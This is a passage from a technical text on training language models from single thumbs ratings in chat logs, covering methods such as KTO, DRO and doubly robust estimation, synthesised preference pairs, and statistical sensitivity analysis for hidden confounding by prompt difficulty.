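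For the smaller model, trained on the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo itself:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With weights | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

The weights in the table are averages from eight regressions, each trained on a different part of the data. With a single regression, the win rate with both techniques was only 14.60%, so most of the gain from adding weighting to the reward shift depends on a stable estimate of the ratio.

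They also tried weighting by entropy, which is high for prompts that could easily belong to either side and low for those that clearly belong to one. This also did better than no weighting. In their data, it gives more weight to the balanced tasks than to the lopsided ones, but it would change nothing in the invented log, because a 70:30 split and a 30:70 split have the same entropy and so get the same weight.

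Another variant weighted the approved examples to resemble the disapproved ones. It gave the best result on one of the three datasets and did worse than no weighting on another. A developer might want this version because it directs training towards prompts on which the system fails. In the invented log, however, each of the 50 approved answers to hard coding prompts would get a weight of 9, and the effective number of approved examples would fall to 226.

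GPT-4 supplied all the scores in UltraFeedback, so these tests had no strict or lenient users and no missing clicks. The conference version (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bound and the reward shift but drops the density ratio.

### A reference point, or a value for each prompt

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses, compares each response with a reference point z₀ instead of a partner. With g = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], as before, and equal weight on both kinds of rating, the loss is

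1 − σ(β(g − z₀)) for an approved response

1 − σ(β(z₀ − g)) for a disapproved one

The reference point, z₀, is meant to measure how far the trained model has moved from the reference model overall. Generating new responses for this would be slow, so KTO combines each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's response, averages g over these mismatched combinations, and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO thus also reassigns responses to other prompts, but only to set a general level. Removing z₀ lowered one model's score on a test of school mathematics from 53.5% to 49.5%.

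All examples in a batch share the same z₀, so a thumbs-up for a writing answer counts as much as one for a hard coding answer. At the start of training, KTO's net push on the invented log has the same pattern as the unweighted classifier's, at half the strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, if the reference point stays fixed, adding a function of the prompt to the reward changes the values KTO maximises, even though it leaves preferences between responses to the same prompt unchanged. They suggest this may help explain why people liked KTO's models more than automatic judges did. For chat logs, this property is a drawback because prompt effects don't cancel.

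The KTO experiments with unpaired data don't test what happens when the approved responses come from easier prompts. In one, 90% of the approved responses were discarded at random and the rest were given about 13 times the weight, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data. The other kept one response per prompt from a public dataset, chosen without regard to difficulty. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons with reference answers, while DPO trained on the pairs won 60%. Neither experiment gave the approved side easier prompts. Giving approved responses more weight makes up for having fewer of them, but it doesn't change the mix of prompts they come from.

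KTO has some protection against mistaken clicks. When g is very far from z₀, an example has almost no effect on training, so the method largely ignores an approved response that the model scores very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues that learns a value V(x) for each prompt, comes closer to the problem. Its loss for a response with rating r is

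½ [r − V(x) − β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]²

A second network learns V alongside the language model. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the correct values of V for the invented log are 0.7 for writing, 0.5 for easy coding and 0.1 for hard coding. Subtracting V from each rating then leaves an average of zero for every kind of prompt, which gives no net push to change the language model. With a single value of 0.5 for all prompts, the average difference would be +0.2 for writing and −0.4 for hard coding, and the confounding would return.

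Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, with a different language model as judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons when they trained a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% with one of 3 billion. The comparison was somewhat unequal because DRO used the numerical scores, whereas KTO used only whether a score was above the average of its batch. KTO could therefore treat a good answer to a hard prompt as disapproved if the other prompts in the batch were easier, which is the kind of error that V(x) can absorb.

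A comparison within DRO is more informative. A version with one baseline value per batch won 72.1% of comparisons with the starting model, and a version with several won 76.6%. Both used the same ratings, so letting the baseline vary helped.

DRO still has to estimate V(x). When each prompt has only one rating, a thumbs-down could mean that the prompt was hard or that the answer was poor, and the network can distinguish the two only by learning from other prompts that it represents as similar. DRO therefore relies on similarity as much as retrieval does, although its network can learn which similarities matter for approval. A user's strictness affects V(x) only if the prompt's wording reveals it.

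Most direct comparisons between paired and unpaired training use split pairs, which don't have this kind of imbalance. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, finds that the links between the form of feedback, the training method and the evaluation are often unclear.

### When one of two models may be wrong

Another way to guard against a bad estimate is to combine two estimates so that the result is right if either one is. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to same-prompt pairs to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's responses to those of the reference model that generated the data.

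The method uses a preference model, which predicts which response a person would choose, and an estimate of the reference model's probabilities, which shows how much more or less likely the new model is to write each response in the data. It starts with the preference model's prediction for the new model's responses. It then adds the preference model's errors on the actual choices in the data, weighted by the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the reference model's.

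If the preference model is right, its errors average zero and the correction has no effect. The correction removes the preference model's error if the probabilities are right. When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so errors of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute on the order of 0.02.

Xu and colleagues checked this on artificial preferences between film reviews, where they knew the true answer. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers, and the reference model by substituting one without the right training. The estimate became much more accurate as data accumulated when either model alone was spoiled, but hardly improved after 800 pairs when both were. On summaries, GPT-4o chose the outputs of their training method over those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On dialogue, a version of the method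 that used the Bradley–Terry model did about as well as DPO.

The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote two independent responses to the same prompt and that a person then compared them. A matched pair meets neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

There is a version for single ratings, in the work of Lin and colleagues. It replaces the preference model with an outcome model ĝ, which predicts the rating of a text, and the reference probabilities with the chance that each reader had of receiving each text. With prompts added, the estimated approval rate of a new model π is

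average of ĝ(x, y′) over the new model's responses y′

+ average over the log of [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · (r − ĝ(x, y))

where π₀ is the system that wrote the logged responses. Suppose ĝ predicts 50% approval for answers to hard coding prompts, when the true figure is 10%. For a new model that answers exactly as the old one did, the ratio is always 1, the second line averages −0.4 on these prompts, and the total is correct. Lin and colleagues conclude that ĝ can safely learn from confounded data, provided that the probabilities in the second line are right.

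They know these probabilities from the random assignment on crowdsourcing platforms. Chat logs lack random assignment, but after the prompt arrives, chat systems usually draw each response at random from many they could have produced. A company that keeps the model and its settings can calculate the probability of the response it showed. Given the system's full input, this draw is independent of how strict the user is. In principle, then, a log of single ratings contains a small experiment at every prompt, which the developer can use without matching ratings into pairs. The prompt effect is harmless here because it adds the same amount whatever the new model answers.

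In practice, the ratio of probabilities quickly becomes too large to manage. If a new model makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a few ratings can dominate the estimate. Xu and colleagues assume that such ratios have an upper limit and cap large ones in training, which reduces the noise but reintroduces some bias. Double robustness also does not protect the estimate when the chance of a click depends on the response, as it does with clarifying questions.

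### Writing the missing response

A developer who wants ordinary preference pairs can take a rated response and generate a second response to the same prompt. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with about 148,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 looked for messages in which users expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise an answer, and found them in about 13% of the conversations. It then summarised what each user seemed to want, for instance shorter and more direct answers.

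In one version of the dataset, the rejected response is the original that the user complained about, and the chosen response is a new one that GPT-4 wrote after reading the summary. This produced 20,281 pairs. Both responses answer the same prompt, so b(x) cancels exactly.

However, the two responses now have different authors, and the newly written one is always the chosen one. Suppose 80% of the new responses contain a bulleted list, compared with 30% of the originals. Among pairs in which only one response has a list, the response with the list is then chosen 90% of the time, whatever users think of lists. Weighting can't correct this, because the dataset has no pairs in which the new response is the rejected one.

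Shi and colleagues also made versions in which a single smaller model wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without. This removes the difference in authorship, but the user never saw either response, and only the summary connects the pair to a real person. The smaller models also followed the summaries less reliably. In a sample of 500 pairs, the response written with the summary fit the user's wishes better about half the time, compared with over 70% for GPT-4. The team discarded the pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model.

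GPT-4 also made these judgements and agreed with human annotators in 57% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 63%. When it judged without the summary, it often favoured the response written without one. The summary contains information the original system lacked, because the user supplied it only after seeing the answer. A pair that favours a brief response because of such information may teach a model to be brief with everyone who sends a similar prompt.

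The two responses also differ in their instructions, even when they have the same author. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to be safe whenever they generated a chosen response, to avoid reproducing harmful preferences. A model could therefore learn that people prefer more cautious answers, even though the caution came from the instruction, not from user feedback.

*DRIFT*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, also uses the answers that users complained about as rejected responses, but takes the chosen ones from the model in training, generating new ones as it improves. The gains over the starting models on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached about 9 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 12 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These gains suggest that complaints are useful even without matching approvals, but the effect of the complaints can't be separated from the effect of which model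 wrote each response, since the chosen responses all come from the model in training and the rejected ones from ChatGPT. AlpacaEval also uses an automatic judge to score answers, and the users who complained never saw the new ones.

The pipeline in *Quark Medical Alignment* is less exposed to this problem because it spoils responses that users liked and improves those they disliked. If the log has equal numbers of liked and disliked responses, the generated response is chosen in half the pairs, so authorship doesn't predict the label. But if users liked 90% of the logged responses, the generated response is rejected in 90% of the pairs, and a reward model can learn to penalise the generator's style. The developer can prevent this by using equal numbers of liked and disliked responses.

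Quark's pair accuracies of 92% and 83% measure how often the response marked as better really is better. This is a useful check on the labels, but it can't detect confounding by authorship. Even if every label in a dataset were correct, a reward model could predict them all by recognising who wrote each response.

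## How large a hidden difference would overturn the result

Balance checks cover only recorded variables. Rosenbaum (2012), in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, describes a study that matched, on 36 characteristics, 344 ovarian cancer patients of one kind of specialist with 344 patients of another. The seven-page paper drew 11 pages of published discussion, nearly all of it about things the researchers had not measured, such as how much tumour remained after surgery. The discussion contained very little data and expressed no continued concern about the 36 matched characteristics. Sensitivity analysis makes such disputes more concrete by calculating how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result.

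No published study seems to have applied this kind of analysis to preference pairs. The closest work is *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. It proposes a way to detect where such context could matter, but not a way to estimate how much of it would overturn a result.

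### A limit on hidden bias

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users like worked examples. The developer takes the matched pairs in which exactly one response has an example and counts how often that response is the approved one. If examples affect nobody's rating and the two chats in each pair are comparable, the response with the example has a 50% chance of being the approved one.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method lets the coin be biased, up to a limit called Γ (gamma). Two chats that look alike in every recorded respect may differ in their odds of getting a response with an example, but by a factor of at most Γ. If those odds are o₁ and o₂, and exactly one of the two responses has an example, it belongs to the first chat with probability

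o₁ / (o₁ + o₂)

The probability that a given response in the pair is the one with the example is between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). In the worst case, the hidden variable that raises the odds of getting an example also determines which of the two users approves. The approved response then has the example with probability Γ/(1 + Γ), which is 50% at Γ = 1 and 67% at Γ = 2.

Rosenbaum introduced this model in 1987 and extended it to case–control studies in 1991. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Using Case Description Information to Reduce Sensitivity to Bias*, restate the later result for sets that contain one case and any number of controls. If m of the J members have the feature, the case has it with a probability of at most

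Γm / (Γm + J − m)

For a pair in which one response has an example, the limit is again Γ/(1 + Γ). If each approved response has three disapproved partners and one of the four responses has an example, the limit is Γ/(Γ + 3), which is 33% at Γ = 1.5, compared with 25% at Γ = 1.

Γ can also describe the ratings. The limit is the same if a hidden difference between two prompts multiplies the odds of approval by Γ and the response with the example always has the easier prompt. In that case, log Γ is the largest hidden difference in the prompt effect b(x).

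The test counts the pairs that favour the feature. If the feature has no effect, the chance of a count at least this high is no greater than it would be for a binomial variable with success probability Γ/(1 + Γ). The developer raises Γ until this upper limit on the p-value exceeds 0.05.

### One hundred pairs

Take 100 pairs that differ in whether the response has a worked example, with the example on the approved side in 65 of them:

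| Γ | Highest chance that a pair favours the example | Highest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 57% | 0.053 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 9 | 90% | nearly 1 |

The result looks strong if there is no hidden bias, but no longer holds at a Γ of about 1.3. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so the p-values are too small if the program used the same response in more than one pair.

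Published findings vary widely in how large a hidden difference would overturn them. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, reports that a study linking heavy smoking to lung cancer becomes doubtful only at Γ = 6, while one linking coffee to heart attacks becomes doubtful at Γ = 1.3. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) found that Chilean pupils who repeated a grade were less likely to repeat another later, a result that holds up to Γ = 1.34.

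Among the coding chats in the invented log, the approval rate is 10% for hard prompts and 50% for easy ones, so difficulty alone changes the odds of approval by a factor of 9. If worked examples appeared only in answers to easy prompts, and every pair combined an easy prompt with a hard one, we would expect 90 of the 100 pairs to favour the example even if nobody cared about examples.

The association between the feature and the hidden variable is usually weaker than that. Rosenbaum and a co-author showed in 2009 how to split Γ into two parts. If a hidden variable multiplies the odds of having the feature by Λ and the odds of the better outcome by Δ, then

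Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

A variable that doubles both gives Γ = 1.25, so one that multiplies both by a little over 2 could explain the 65 pairs. In the earlier example, where caveats appear in 80% of answers to hard prompts and 20% of answers to easy ones, Λ is 16 and Δ is 9. Γ is then 145/25 = 5.8, which is well below 9 but far above 1.3.

The caveat example also shows that a finding can survive a fairly large Γ and still be false. When a program matches coding responses on topic alone, the approved response is the one without a caveat in about 77 of every 100 pairs where only one response has a caveat. That result would survive a hidden bias of up to Γ ≈ 2.2. A developer who expected a hidden bias of at most 2 would therefore conclude that users dislike caveats, although users in this log don't care about them.

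### Why a million pairs do not help

A small sample is part of the reason the worked-example finding is so fragile. If the example stays on the approved side in 65% of pairs, more data make the finding sturdier, but only up to a point:

| Pairs | Γ at which the finding fails |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.66 |
| 10,000 | 1.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.85 |
| No limit | 1.86 |

The last figure is the design sensitivity, which Rosenbaum introduced in the 2004 paper. For this test it is the odds in the pairs, 65/35, or about 1.86. More pairs make the observed share more precise, but a hidden bias of 1.86 would produce a 65% share in a dataset of any size. Rosenbaum points out in the later paper that biases of this kind generally don't shrink as the sample grows.

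If a feature is on the approved side in 50.5% of a million pairs, the p-value at Γ = 1 is about 10⁻²³, but the design sensitivity is only 1.02, so a hidden difference that shifts the odds by 2% could explain the result.

The limit also depends on which claim is tested. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes the method as best suited to testing whether a treatment has no effect on any individual. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that worked examples matter to someone, but some users may like them while others find them tedious. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) tests whether the effect is positive on balance and allows its direction to vary between people. When successes are no more common than failures, the design sensitivity for this claim is the ratio of the two success rates. In the earlier comparison, where users approved 60% of long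 responses and 40% of short ones, it is 1.5, compared with 2.25 for the claim that length matters to someone. Wilson's test needs pairs matched on the feature, because pairs matched on the ratings leave out ties. Wilson considers it hopeless to establish very small relative effects from observational data.

A better choice of data or test can raise the limit. In the ovarian cancer study, one group of patients had more weeks of side effects. A standard test could not rule out a hidden bias of 1.6 as the explanation, but a test that could concentrate on the pairs with the largest differences ruled out biases up to 1.96. A thumbs rating doesn't record how strong the approval or disapproval is, so this test has no direct equivalent for single ratings. But the developer can define approval or disapproval more narrowly. Small, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Case Definition and Design Sensitivity*,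 found that a narrower definition of a case can raise the design sensitivity in favourable circumstances.

For example, a service might let users give a reason for a thumbs-down. If worked examples are on the approved side in 65% of all pairs, but in 80% of the pairs whose disapproved response was marked "hard to follow", the design sensitivity is 1.86 for all pairs and 4 for the smaller group. The gain could be spurious if worked examples change which reason people give. Chen and colleagues, who apply the idea to subtypes of breast cancer, add a second parameter to allow for this kind of selection.

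### The worst pair and the typical pair

Γ is an upper limit on the hidden bias in every pair, so the pair with the most hidden bias determines how large Γ must be. For the coding pairs matched on topic alone, Γ must be 9, even though 40% of those pairs compare prompts of equal difficulty.

Several methods relax this worst-case assumption. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) interprets Γ as an average over pairs instead of a maximum. For caveats, the odds are 5.8 in pairs that combine an easy prompt with a hard one, but 3.3 over all coding pairs that differ in caveats. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) does not assume the hidden variable takes its worst value in every pair, and reports that even a small relaxation can raise the design sensitivity substantially.

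*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) limits the bias in most pairs and leaves the rest unrestricted. This suits a log in which most prompts are well matched and a few are not. Suppose hidden differences completely determine the result in some of the worked example's 100 pairs, and the other pairs are unbiased. The finding holds if 13 pairs are determined this way, but not if 14 are. A developer can roughly judge whether that number is plausible by reading the pairs, which is harder to do for an odds ratio.

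The allowance for hidden differences must also cover poor matching. The original method assumes that the two members of a pair have identical recorded characteristics, but retrieved prompts are only similar. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (2024), the same calculation remains valid for inexact matches, but the measure of bias depends on both the hidden confounding and the quality of the matching. A developer who would accept Γ = 1.5 for two wordings of the same question should therefore use a larger value when one prompt asks for a wedding toast and the other for a retirement speech.

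### A check for single pairs

Rosenbaum's test concerns a feature across many pairs, but a developer cleaning a dataset has to decide which individual pairs to keep. The earlier model of ratings, in which the log-odds of approval are the sum of quality q and a prompt effect b, leads to a simple check.

Let D be an estimate of how much better the approved response is than the disapproved one, in log-odds. Suppose the estimate has absorbed a hidden difference h between the two prompts, so the true gap in quality is D − h. If hidden differences multiply the odds by at most Γ, then h is at most log Γ, and

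true gap ≥ D − log Γ

A hidden difference of the permitted size could reverse the implied preference if D is smaller than log Γ, but not if D is larger.

| Γ | log Γ | Estimated preference needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 9 | 2.20 | 90% |

A developer could drop the pairs that fail or give them less weight. This suggestion comes only from the model and isn't an established method, and there seem to be no experiments on whether it improves training.

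The filter's weak point is D, because the quality estimate may itself be confounded. The reward model that learned to penalise caveats scores two equally good answers 1.19 apart if only one has a caveat. Such a pair passes the check at Γ = 3, so the filter would keep it. Filtering might even make the dataset worse, since the pairs with the largest estimated gaps include those in which the largest hidden differences have entered the estimate.

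The estimate should therefore come from other data, such as a reward model trained on same-prompt pairs. That model's scores include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so the developer would first have to subtract the average score of several new responses to the same prompt. The developer would also have to rescale the scores to the log-odds of a thumbs-up, because log Γ is on that scale. In the invented log, a correct estimate would be zero for every pair, and every pair would fail at any Γ above 1, as it should.

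### E-values and benchmarks

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a measure that needs no choice of Γ. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden variable must have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the variables already controlled, to explain an observed association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

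In their main example, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breast-fed infants to die of respiratory infections. The E-value is 7.2 for this estimate and 3.0 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect.

Matched preference pairs give an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio. VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio when the outcome is common. For the 65 pairs, the odds ratio is 1.86 and its square root is 1.36, which gives an E-value of about 2.1. The E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.4.

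The two associations need not be equal, as the caveats show. In the invented log, users approve 42% of coding responses without a caveat and 18% of those with one, a risk ratio of 2.33 and an E-value of 4.1. Difficulty has a ratio of 5 with approval (50% against 10%) and 4 with caveats, since 80% of the responses with a caveat and 20% of the others answer hard prompts. One of these is below the E-value. But VanderWeele and Ding's formula for the largest distortion that two such associations can cause gives

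5 × 4 / (5 + 4 − 1) = 2.5

which is more than 2.33, so difficulty could explain the whole association. In this log it does.

Critics often object that the E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it adds no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are. VanderWeele and Ding themselves warn that it ignores measurement error and selection bias. On a chat service, selection bias can arise when the response affects whether a user clicks. A rare confounder may also bias the result less than the formula allows. To prevent misuse, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the specific confounders that might be missing and comparing the E-value with known associations.

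*Making Sense of Sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) builds such comparisons into its method for linear regression. The method measures a hidden variable by the share of the remaining variation it explains in the treatment and in the outcome. The robustness value is the share that, if equal for both, would eliminate the estimated effect. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents it alongside the E-value as one of two common measures. The robustness value for the caveats in the 1,000 coding chats is about 24%. Difficulty explains 36% of the variation in caveats and 13% of the remaining variation in approval, which is just enough to eliminate the effect.

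To judge whether such figures are plausible, Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden variable with a measured one, the benchmark. A developer might ask whether a confounder twice as strong as prompt length would overturn the result. However, the hidden variable may not resemble the benchmark. In a real log, prompt length may hardly affect approval while difficulty affects it strongly. A variable used for exact matching can't serve as a benchmark, because it no longer differs within the pairs. The method also relies on linear regression, which only approximates yes/no outcomes such as thumbs ratings.

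### Splitting real pairs and matching them again

A developer can also measure the confounding that remains after matching by starting from data where the right answer is known. Economists call this a within-study comparison. LaLonde (1986) replaced the control group in a randomised trial of a job-training programme with people from national surveys, and found that standard adjustments often failed to recover the trial's result.

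Later researchers created the confounding themselves. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) describes how to thin a randomised trial so that people's characteristics influence which treatment they appear to have received. The thinned data look like data from an observational study, but the full trial still provides the correct effect. *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) adds a guarantee that the correct effect can, in principle, be recovered from the thinned data, and applies the method to a trial with about 70,000 observations whose background variables are texts.

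This design would also provide the harder test of retrieval suggested earlier, because same-prompt pairs contain both responses to every prompt. The experimenters would set aside some pairs for testing and measure the difficulty of the other prompts without giving it to the matching program. For each of these other prompts, they would keep either the chosen or the rejected response, with a 75% chance of keeping the chosen one if the prompt is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. They would label the chosen responses thumbs-up and the rejected ones thumbs-down.

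This creates a prompt effect of known size. If the experimenters keep the chosen response with probability k, the odds of approval for every response to that prompt are k/(1 − k) times what they would be under an even split. This factor is 3 for easy prompts and 1/3 for hard ones, so an easy prompt multiplies the odds by 9 relative to a hard one, as in the invented log. Other values of k would produce weaker or stronger confounding.

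The retrieval program then matches the remaining responses, and the experimenters train a reward model or a DPO model on the resulting pairs and test it against the original human judgements. They also need two other training sets for comparison. The first comes from an even split, with a probability of 50% for every prompt, and shows how much accuracy is lost just by breaking up the pairs. Yin and colleagues tested Relative Preference Optimization in a similar way. The second uses the uneven split, but the program also matches on difficulty. If this doesn't restore the accuracy, something other than the missing difficulty label is reducing it.

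In other applications, weighting can replace thinning, and the two gave similar results in the 2020 paper. Weighting would not work here because it would leave both responses to each prompt in the log, where the retrieval program could match them again.

Earlier experiments covered parts of this test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the strength of confounding in Anthropic-HH but kept the same-prompt pairs intact. Jung and colleagues gave the approved and disapproved sides different mixes of prompts but didn't match the prompts by similarity.

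The test can also help in choosing Γ. Suppose the response with a worked example is the approved one in 55% of the relevant pairs after an even split and in 65% after an uneven split. The odds are 1.22 and 1.86, so matching has left a bias of about 1.5, the ratio between them. With Γ set to 1.5, the p-value for the finding from 100 pairs could be as high as 0.18, so the finding is no longer statistically significant. The experimenters could repeat this for length, lists, caveats and other features, and use the largest ratio as a starting point for Γ.

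This value depends on how much confounding the experimenters add, and a real log may contain more. The original judgements also come from comparisons rather than single ratings, so the test leaves out selective clicking and differences between strict and lenient users unless the experimenters simulate them.

A company that also runs side-by-side comparisons with some of its users can look for the bias in its own log. If users prefer the response with an example in 55% of these comparisons, but that response has the higher rating in 70% of matched pairs from the log, the odds differ by a factor of 1.9. Part of this gap may arise because people judge differently when they see two responses, or because different users took part. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) develops this idea for medicine, using trial data to put a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding. This method can't give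 an upper bound, because hidden biases in opposite directions can cancel. Close agreement between the log and the comparisons would therefore not show that Γ is near 1.
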